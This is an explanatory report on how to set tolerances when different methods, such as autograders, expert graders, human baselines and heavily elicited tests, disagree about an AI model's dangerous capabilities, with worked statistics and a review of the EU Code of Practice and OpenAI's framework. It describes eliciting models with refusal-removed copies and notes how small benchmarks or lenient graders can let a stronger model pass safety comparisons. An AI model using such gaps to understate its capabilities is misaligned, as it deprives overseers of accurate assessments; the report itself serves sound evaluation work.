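# Setting agreement tolerances when different methods measure the same AI capability

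## Four ways to measure a dangerous capability, and what it means for two to agree

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something, or help a person do something, that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests, and they usually run several kinds on the same model because each has its own weaknesses. The results often differ. For example, a model's answers may get expert-level scores from a grading program but mediocre scores from biologists. Evaluators then have to decide whether the gap is small enough to count as agreement. The largest gap that still counts is called the tolerance.

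The gap matters because of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in that category and in cybersecurity. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments,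 it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an upcoming model, Astra.

These definitions don't include test scores, so somebody has to decide which score on which test amounts to "meaningful" assistance. In its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists this decision among the hardest parts of the work. In practice, a threshold often becomes a cut-off on a particular test, and a change of method can then move a model across that cut-off.

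### Measuring help with a laboratory protocol

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could guide a novice through a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step procedure for an experiment. The most direct method is an uplift trial, in which one group attempts the task with the model, another attempts it with only the internet, and the evaluators compare how far each group gets. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink), a methods paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls such trials the gold standard but describes them as slow and expensive, since participants sometimes need weeks. Developers release models faster than that, so evaluators rely on four other kinds of measurement.

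One way is to give people the same written task as the model and use their performance, the human baseline, to interpret the model's score. A score of 55% on a protocol test is worrying if trained virologists average 40%, and much less so if first-year students average 80%. Good baselines are expensive. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience, paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading, and had at least two attempt every task. It used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. An average would have been lower and made the same model look stronger. The choice of people matters as much, and so do the time, pay and outside resources they get.

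Another method uses an autograder, a program, often a language model, that scores a model's answers in place of a person. In the AISI method, the model under test writes a long plan for an experiment, and the autograder scores it from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail in the laboratory, while a plan that scores 5 or above counts as feasible. The autograder scores each plan ten times and the evaluators keep the median. RAND, a research organisation, found that its best autograder did as well as a small pilot group of nonexpert human graders and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported only preliminary evidence of parity with experts on laboratory instructions and called for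 a more rigorous study.

An autograder can score a plan too low when the plan uses a valid approach that the rubric's writers did not think of, or too high when the autograder hallucinates a step that the plan does not contain. Pencharz and colleagues asked experts to re-grade a small sample of plans for genetically modifying petunias. The autograder had scored all of these plans as feasible, but the experts lowered more than 70% of the scores. The rubric required the plan to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene, and the autograder had often accepted a generic one. The plans came from models of late 2024. Because the sample included only plans that had passed, the re-grading could reveal scores that were too high but not scores that were too low.

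A model's result also depends on how hard evaluators work at elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, more computation or fine-tuning. In a heavily elicited version of the protocol test, evaluators might use a copy of the model trained not to refuse, give it the relevant papers and let it revise its plan several times. The aim is to match what a determined misuser could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that such tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, and longer if the first findings need follow-up.

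Too little elicitation understates the capability. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that elicitation can also overfit. This happens when evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions that supply the final score. The Network recommends splitting the questions: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. The reported score then rests on fewer questions, so chance affects it more. Better prompting methods often appear within months of a model's release, so a test that was thorough in March may understate the capability by September.

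The lightweight test, at the other end, is a quick and mostly automated run with little elicitation. For the protocol example, it might consist of a few hundred short questions about laboratory technique. Evaluators can finish it within days. AISI calls its question-and-answer tests its broadest and fastest tool, and always combines them with other methods for a full assessment. OpenAI likewise pairs frequent automated tests with expert-led "deep dives". A model may know facts about a protocol without being able to plan one. Scores also rise if the questions have leaked into the training data, and they stop being informative once every strong model gets nearly everything right. These errors matter little when a model is far below a threshold, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that close to the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to a real step toward the dangerous capability.

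### Three comparisons that look alike

The four kinds of measurement overlap. A single test can use heavy elicitation, automated grading and a human baseline, so "the automated and the human results disagree" may mean different things in different reports.

When two graders score the same answers, any gap between their scores comes from the grading. For example, the autograder and the experts read the same petunia plans with the same rubric, and at least one of them applied it wrongly.

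In other cases, evaluators have tested the same model with two procedures and got different results. Pencharz and colleagues ran the petunia task with and without a curated set of scientific papers. With the papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success score rose by 30%, while o1-preview's performance hardly depended on them. Both scores for a model can be correct, because they describe different users, one with no literature to hand and one who has found the right papers. The evaluator has to choose which user the threshold is about.

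Results can also differ between two tasks meant to measure the same capability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 overview from a Washington think tank, reports an example. In one study, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. One of the measurements may be flawed, or writing a protocol and carrying it out may be separate capabilities. If they are separate, no tolerance would make the results comparable.

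### Bias, scatter and the method taken as the reference

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for longer. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) had 17 people breathe into two meters, one large and one small, that measure how fast a person can exhale. The average difference between the meters, called the bias, was only 2.1 litres per minute, but individual people's readings differed by up to about 80 litres per minute. Some people scored higher on the large meter and others on the small one, so this random scatter mostly cancelled out in the average. If an autograder always scores 15 points too high, evaluators can subtract 15, but they cannot correct for scatter this way because they do not know whether it raised or lowered the score of the model they are testing.

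Some scatter arises because a method doesn't reproduce its own results. Repeatability is how closely a method agrees with itself when it measures the same thing twice. On the large meter, two readings from the same person can be expected to differ by less than about 43 litres per minute 95% of the time; on the small one, by less than about 56. Poor repeatability limits how closely two methods can agree, so even a perfect new method will fail to agree with a noisy established one. An autograder whose score for one answer typically moves by 8 points between runs cannot meet a tolerance of 5 points on a single run. Blaming the experts, the rubric or the model before checking the autograder's repeatability would be a mistake.

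Evaluators also have to say which method they treat as closest to the truth, the reference method. Bland and Altman distinguish calibration, in which an instrument measures a quantity whose true value is already known, from method comparison, in which neither instrument is certainly right. AI evaluation is nearly always method comparison. Expert graders are the usual reference, but how much they deserve that role varies. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded material from tests of chemical and biological misuse and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 on one scale and 0.85 on another. This statistic is near 1 when almost all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, and near 0 when it comes from the graders. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), where experts rated AI-written research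 plans, it was negative. Two experts rating the same plan differed, on average, by more than the difference between AI systems that the study set out to measure, so an autograder's failure to match them would have been very little evidence about the autograder's quality.

### Correlation is not agreement

Researchers often report agreement as a correlation, which is 1 when the points on a graph of one method's scores against the other's fall exactly on a rising straight line. The invented scores below show what a correlation leaves out. Experts and two autograders, P and Q, scored five models on the protocol test, and the cut-off for stronger safeguards is 60.

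| Model | Experts | Autograder P | Autograder Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 37 | 34 |
| B | 31 | 46 | 19 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 52 |
| D | 52 | 67 | 40 |
| E | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| Correlation with experts | | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Autograder P always scores models 15 points higher than the experts do. Its correlation with the experts is still exactly 1, because correlation uses only each score's distance from its own method's average. The experts average 42 and P averages 57, so the distances are the same for both (−20, −11, −2, 10 and 23). But model D gets 52 from the experts and 67 from P, so it needs stronger safeguards under P's score but not under the experts' score.

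Autograder Q has no bias, because its errors of 12 points up and 12 points down cancel out. Its correlation is clearly worse, and it puts two pairs of models in the wrong order, but it places all five models on the same side of the cut-off as the experts do.

P therefore agrees with the experts on rank but not on score, and it leads to a different decision on model D. Q agrees with them on every decision but not on rank or score. Which kind of agreement matters depends on the use. Agreement on rank is enough to show that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. Comparing a model's score under one method with a human baseline measured under another requires agreement on score. A release decision requires only that the method put the model on the correct side of the cut-off. That agreement is fragile, because with a cut-off of 45 instead of 60, P and Q would each contradict the experts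 on two of the five models.

Real data show the same pattern. Bland and Altman compared two meters whose readings had a correlation of 0.94, and still judged their agreement unacceptable for clinical use. They also pointed out that a wide range of subjects inflates the correlation, which can happen when an autograder is validated on a mix of old, weak models and new, strong ones. In *FUSE*, a language model's scores kept roughly to the experts' order but ran higher on a 100-point scale. Its scores for how well a model resists misuse had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' and were 23.8 points higher, which made models look safer. Its scores for how harmful a model's output is had a rank correlation of 0.63 and were 18.4 points higher, which made models look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the automated scores to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

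Current guidance does not always guard against this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, asks developers to publish how well an autograder matches human graders. Its sample of exemplary reporting gives a rank correlation of about 0.8 and adds that the experts found no egregious errors. Autograder P's rank correlation would be a perfect 1. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so it does not set a sufficient level of agreement. The International Network tells evaluators to validate autograders against human judgments on a representative sample, but it does not name a level either.

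For the breathing meters, Bland and Altman thought a difference of 10 litres per minute harmless, because it would not change how a doctor treats a patient, and a difference of 100 probably too large. Where the line falls between them they called a matter of judgment, ideally settled before the data come in. For AI models it is still open whose judgment that should be (the evaluator's, the developer's, or a regulator's, for instance through the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice) and what it should rest on. There are five main answers:

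1. A grader agrees with experts if it differs from them no more than they differ from each other.
2. Two methods agree if nearly all the differences between them stay within a limit that the evaluators fixed in advance.
3. No difference in scores means anything until evaluators have shown that both methods measure the same capability.
4. The tolerance should follow from the decision at stake and from what a wrong decision in either direction would cost.
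5. The strongest credible result should count, whether or not the other methods agree with it.

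## What rules and company frameworks require when measurements are compared

The EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the International Network's best-practice document all rely on more than one kind of measurement, but none sets a numerical tolerance. The Code comes closest, with one margin for comparing a model with a threshold and another for comparing a new model with an older one. But it describes these margins only as "appropriate", "negligible" or "sufficiently wide", so developers have to choose the numbers and justify them to the regulator.

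The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out one way to meet these obligations. The Code is voluntary. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's obligations are binding, however, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Following the Code does not conclusively prove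 compliance, so the AI Office can still question a signatory's chosen margin.

### From quick tests to a full assessment

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. These may be automated tests that start at set trigger points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when more users get access. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework.

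Lighter-touch evaluations don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation in Appendix 3 of the Code. A full evaluation needs state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could achieve. It also needs a qualified team with enough time (the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most cases) and, with some exceptions, independent external evaluators. A developer that follows the Code can therefore easily get two results for one model, a low one from a quick test and a higher one from the full evaluation.

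Depending on the quick test results, the developer broadens or deepens its assessment, or moves to a full one. The Code doesn't specify a score, or a rise in score, that would require this. Developers must complete the full process before they place a model on the market, whatever the quick tests found, and this is the Code's main protection against a misleading quick test. That protection is weaker during development, when a developer may use a model internally for months while relying on little more than quick tests.

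The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report. It must contain all the results that matter for understanding the risks and describe how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model. It must also show how scores compare with human baselines, where there are any, and across model versions and evaluation settings. The AI Office can then see that a model scored, say, 40 with light elicitation and 62 with heavy elicitation. But no clause defines which score counts, or how wide the gap may be before the developer has to resolve it.

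The standards for full evaluations are also qualitative. The Code's glossary suggests that developers show a test is valid through large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs with stronger and weaker prompts, and reports of how far human annotators agree. Evaluators would need all of this to work out a sensible tolerance, but the glossary gives no minimum sample size or level of agreement. It defines reproducibility as getting "consistent" results under the same conditions but sets no threshold for how close those results must be.

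Measure 7.6 of the Code is the closest thing to a rule about conflicting methods, and it applies after the developer has submitted its report. Developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for the model's safety, such as a development that suggests the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A better-elicited test that contradicts an earlier one could qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether the difference is material.

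### The safety margin below a threshold

Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. When developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, safeguards that fail, and errors in the assessment itself. Samwald and colleagues give under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as examples of such errors.

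That last phrase implies a comparison of methods, because a developer can learn how accurate its past tests were only by comparing them with better ones, such as later tests of the same models with heavier elicitation. The developer can then use the size of the past differences to help estimate the margin it needs now.

The Code does not settle how large the margin should be. Suppose, as an invented example, that a risk tier begins at a score of 60 on the protocol test and a new model scores 48. The developer's three previous models gained 6, 8 and 13 points when outside evaluators tried harder to elicit their capabilities. If the developer adds the average gain of 9 points, the new model stays below the tier at 57, but if it adds the largest gain, the model reaches the tier at 61. Both margins take the earlier gains into account, as the Code requires. The developer also has little reason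 to think that 13 points is the largest possible gain, because it has only three earlier models to go by.

The Code allows developers to express risk in words such as "moderate", so the margin may not be a number. The developer must still describe it in the Model Report, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model would no longer hold. The AI Office receives this report with no redactions except those required by national security law. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. Outside evaluators may therefore never learn what margin a developer used, which makes it hard to establish a common practice.

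### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code's only explicit tolerance for comparing scores is in Appendix 2, which allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the safe reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model can qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

To serve as the reference, a model must either have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and have its Model Report with the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. An older model may therefore qualify without a full assessment under the Code. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable, and the developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough if it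 built the model itself or has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On the relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
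- There are no known differences between the models, for example in tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

A developer whose model meets these conditions doesn't need independent external evaluations of that risk before release. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, as it otherwise would, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model has the status for every systemic risk identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. The developer still has to assess the model itself and explain in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria.

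Because of the exemption from outside evaluation, a developer whose lightweight benchmarks miss a new capability may also lose the external test that could have revealed it. The third condition prevents a developer from relying on benchmark scores alone when it knows it has given the new model more powerful tools, but it doesn't help with differences that nobody has noticed.

If the older model later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

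### How large is a negligible margin?

The benchmark condition needs some tolerance to be workable. If a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, it has about a one-in-two chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark. Across five independent benchmarks, the probability that it scores higher on none of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With no tolerance, a developer would therefore nearly always have to reject the new model.

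The clause's tolerance depends on how one reads it, and one possible reading is that a new model passes if its lead is within the statistical margin of error. Suppose both models get about 70% of the answers right on a 300-question benchmark. The standard error of each score, which measures how much it would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 3.7 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points. A model that scored 76% would then count as no better than one that scored 70%. On a 100-question benchmark, the margin would be almost ±13 points, so a developer could get a stronger model accepted by using a smaller test.

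The word "negligible" suggests a stricter reading, in which the margin of error itself must be small. Under the same assumptions, a margin of 1 point would require about 16,000 questions. Comparing the two models question by question would usually reduce that number, because both answer the same easy and hard questions. Even so, a lightweight test of a few hundred questions would be unlikely to meet this standard.

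The Code also requires developers to incorporate "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference model. In the 300-question example, a developer that wanted 95% confidence that the new model was no more capable would need it to score about 6 points below the reference. The Code therefore appears to permit a small lead in one phrase and require a deficit in another. It gives no number for either margin and does not explain how to combine them. The conflict matters less on larger tests, because both margins shrink as the number of questions grows.

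Developers may also disregard minor increases in capability that cause "no material increase" in the systemic risk. This tolerance depends on how much the risk changes, which a benchmark score alone cannot show. Small increases can also add up if each accepted model becomes the reference for the next.

Another comparison in the Code has no margin. Commitment 6 requires developers to protect their models against theft, but exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The commitment doesn't specify which tests should establish that a model is inferior, or what to do if it is weaker on some tests and stronger on others.

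### What the AI Office has added since

The AI Office could settle some of these questions through guidance, but its published guidance and discussions so far concern other parts of the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office met with signatories on 17 July 2026 and discussed monitoring after release and clauses that let a developer respond to competitors' unsafe systems. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

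A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission conducts its own model evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation's subjects include access to models, the selection of independent experts and proceedings that can end in a fine. The Commission may soon test a model that its developer has already tested and get a different result. A developer facing a fine will have good reason to contest how the two results are compared.

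Outside observers have criticised how much the rules leave to developers. GovAI's report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds biological evaluations hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standard format. Some of its recommendations would need new AI Office guidance or a revised Code.

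Developers make choices that shape their results, such as what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. Martino Lena argues that they don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without prescribing them. Her criticism is only partly right for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and of their reasons for relying on particular methods. But they have to show these records only to the AI Office, and only when it asks.

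The proposed standard format would make it possible to calculate the difference between two companies' results, and the proposed taxonomy could reveal the tolerances that developers already apply. Neither would determine how large a tolerance should be.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the work similarly between automated tests and expert deep dives. OpenAI calls the tests "scalable evaluations" because they have to keep up with models that it now improves more often, sometimes without a major new training run. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes the tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

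According to a line of the framework quoted in the same commentary, OpenAI regards any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a frontier model can do. If a deep dive finds more capability than a scalable evaluation did, the two results are therefore compatible. A deep dive that finds *less* capability is harder to explain. A score is a lower bound only if the test and the grading are sound, and the questions in the automated test may have leaked into the training data, or the autograder may have been too generous, as AISI's was with the petunia plans.

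The framework has no numerical limit on how far the two kinds of evaluation may differ, so people have to weigh the evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approving a deployment, evaluating further or strengthening protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. This process lets the company respond before its testing is complete, as it did in August 2026 over "preliminary evidence" about Astra. But outsiders cannot predict what gap between results would lead the group to ask for more tests.

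These arrangements may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already follows the structure of the EU Code, with sections on risk analysis, deciding whether risks are acceptable, and risk tiers. As a signatory, OpenAI has also committed to the Code's safety margin. When it calls a result a lower bound, it therefore also has to allow for how much higher the true capability might be, and describe that allowance to the AI Office.

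### Advice from measurement bodies

The International Network's best-practice document, published in July 2026, does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator who followed its advice on validating autograders would find autograder P's 15-point bias, but would not learn from the document whether 15 points is too much.

This restraint is reasonable because the same bias matters much more close to a threshold. But when a release depends on the comparison, someone still has to judge how much the bias matters. Under the Code, the developer makes that judgment first, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

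## First view: a grader agrees if it differs from experts no more than experts differ from each other

Suppose an evaluation team has 200 protocol plans to grade and two biologists who could grade them. The biologists would disagree about some plans, but the team would normally be content to publish either one's grades, so it has already accepted that much disagreement. On the first view, an autograder can replace one of the biologists if it differs from each of them no more than they differ from each other.

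The main argument for this view is that a fixed standard can be impossible to meet on one task and too easy on another. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of real professional work, had experts compare work from their own occupations, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. They would have failed a standard of 90% agreement. On a task where experts agree 98% of the time, a grader could meet that same standard while disagreeing with experts five times as often as they disagree with each other.

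This view only requires an autograder to be about as good as one more expert. A better autograder could agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. If each biologist judges 90% of plans correctly and their errors are independent, two biologists agree on 82% of plans (0.9² = 81% where both are right, plus 0.1² = 1% where both are wrong). A perfect autograder would agree with each of them on 90%.

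Researchers who use language models as graders often apply this standard. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "standard practice" to trust an automated judge that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. RAND had the same standard in mind when it looked for parity between its autograder and experts on laboratory instructions. But most worked-out examples come from outside dangerous-capability testing.

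### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. Its weakness is that graders can agree by luck. Two people who each toss their own coin to pass or fail plans will agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each possible grade, evaluators multiply the share of answers given that grade by one grader by the share given it by the other. Pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It suits two graders who choose between categories such as pass and fail. For ordered grades, a weighted version counts small disagreements less than large ones.

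Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with categories, ordered grades or numbers. That makes it useful when a dozen experts have each graded a different part of the sample. With two graders and no missing grades, it is usually close to kappa.

For numerical scores, such as AISI's scale from 0 to 10, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the answers. Its formula counts differences in how strict the graders are on average separately from the remaining scatter:

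ICC = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + σ²(graders) + σ²(scatter)]

A second common version leaves out σ²(graders), so it ignores differences in strictness. Autograder P, which has a constant 15-point bias, has an ICC with the experts of 0.72 in the first version and 1.00 in the second. A developer that reports "the ICC" without saying which version it used could be hiding a large bias.

Like a correlation, the ICC depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If the graders' errors have a variance of 50 and the quality of the plans has a variance of 450, the ICC is 450/500, or 0.90. If the quality of the plans has a variance of only 50, the same errors give an ICC of 0.50. Evaluators who compare an autograder's ICC with the experts' ICC therefore have to calculate both on the same answers.

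### When successes are rare

Most answers in a dangerous-capability test may be failures, but the few successes are the ones that matter. The invented results below compare an autograder with one expert on 200 plans in three situations.

| | Successes common | Successes rare | Successes rare, autograder fails every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the expert passes | 10 | 10 | 15 |
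| Only the autograder passes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both fail | 90 | 175 | 185 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

When successes are common, each grader passes half of the plans, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. When successes are rare, each grader passes 15 plans, or 7.5%. Chance agreement is then 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.861, because two graders who fail nearly every plan will mostly agree whatever the plans contain. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 0.28.

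The fall in kappa reflects a real weakness in the autograder. It passes 90 of the 100 plans that the expert passed when successes are common, but only 5 of 15 when they are rare. Percent agreement is the same in both cases, and when successes are rare, it would be even higher for an autograder that failed every plan without reading it.

This effect appears in real data. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that grade safety give the same verdict when an exchange appears in different languages. One set contained 300 exchanges, in English and five translations, in which a model was asked for decisions or advice in areas such as finance. Almost none of the replies were refusals. When grading whether a reply was a refusal, Command-A gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time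 and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so 99.88% of the time. These percentages alone would suggest that the two models were equally reliable, but Command-A had an alpha of 0.00 and Gemini-2.5-Flash had an alpha of 0.86.

But when successes are rare, a few answers can change kappa and alpha a great deal. If the autograder in the second column had found 7 of the expert's 15 passes instead of 5, kappa would have risen from 0.28 to 0.39. The same two-answer improvement in the first column would have raised it only from 0.80 to 0.82. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore report percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures.

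The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another measure, AC1, because kappa can be low even when graders agree on nearly everything. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For pass/fail grades, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the two graders pass. It is 0.50 when half the answers pass and shrinks as passes become rare. The reasoning is that graders who agree on many obvious failures are mostly not guessing. In the second column the estimate is 0.139, so AC1 is 0.88.

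AC1 is more stable than kappa, but it is a poor choice for this purpose. It gives 0.92 to the autograder that fails every plan, which is higher than the score it gives to the autograder that finds a third of the successes. Evaluators would learn more from the share of the expert's passes that the autograder also passed and the share of the autograder's passes that the expert confirmed. Both shares are one in three in the second column.

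### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They introduced these labels to discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

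Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for the study of texts and media, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. He presented these limits as customary, not derived from a theory. He argued that the standard should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences, and far higher when lives depend on the result. Evaluators of biological capabilities who cite 0.80 as Krippendorff's standard should therefore treat it as a starting point.

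The two scales can classify the same result differently. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots such as flattery and claims to have human feelings, reported a kappa of 0.71 between its autograder and human annotators. That is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but in the tentative range on Krippendorff's. The human annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76, so they too would have failed a fixed limit of 0.80. Supporters of the first view would say that comparing 0.71 with 0.76 is more informative than either label.

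### How close is close enough?

This view replaces a fixed cut-off with a comparison, but evaluators still have to decide how much less an autograder may agree with experts than experts agree with each other. Some report the gap and call it small. The autograder in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. It was also much cheaper, since experts needed more than an hour for each comparison. But if each comparison had only two possible outcomes, chance would produce 50% agreement. The autograder would then be 16 points above chance and the experts 21, so the autograder's agreement above chance would be about a quarter lower than the experts'.

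Huang, Zhu and colleagues took a similar approach. Three pairs of annotators each labelled 30 responses, and the autograder labelled all 90. The kappa between the autograder and people differed by 0.05 from the kappa between people, so they concluded that the autograder was about as consistent with people as people were with each other. That conclusion is plausible, but 90 responses are too few to establish it. The 95% margin of error on the human kappa alone is roughly ±0.14, and the three pairs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. In a second study, with 180 new responses, the autograder's kappa was 0.65 and the humans' was 0.73.

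Huang, Liu and colleagues instead accepted an autograder if its kappa fell within the range for pairs of human experts. Five experts formed ten pairs, whose kappas ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 when judging whether a proposed law met scientific constraints. The autograder's kappa on this task was 0.82, equal to that of the pair that agreed least. Adding experts tends to widen the range, which makes this standard easier to meet.

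An explicit statistical limit appears in the work of Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*. They compared 54 language models with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers, each of which the graders checked against a correct reference answer. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 models passed. Han and colleagues then calculated how far each model's average kappa with the annotators lay from the annotators' kappa with each other:

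z = (κ of the model − average human κ) / standard deviation of the human κ values

They called a model "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and 23 models qualified. Four more scored above 1 because they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The kappa step can catch graders like autograder P. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

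One standard deviation is a strict limit here, at only about 0.02 to 0.03 in kappa. It is also fragile, because it is calculated from only three values, one for each pair of annotators. If the pairs had agreed less evenly, the tolerance would have been wider, even with the same average. Whether a model passes also depends on the centre of the range. Han and colleagues give the average human kappa as 0.801, but their published z-scores are centred near 0.78. A model with a kappa of 0.765 counts as human-like in their results, but would not if the centre were 0.801.

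### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this view into a formal test of whether a language model can replace a human grader. The test needs at least three experts who have graded the same 50 to 100 answers. Evaluators leave out one expert at a time and check, for each answer, whether the autograder or that expert comes closer to the remaining experts' grades. A tie counts in favour of both.

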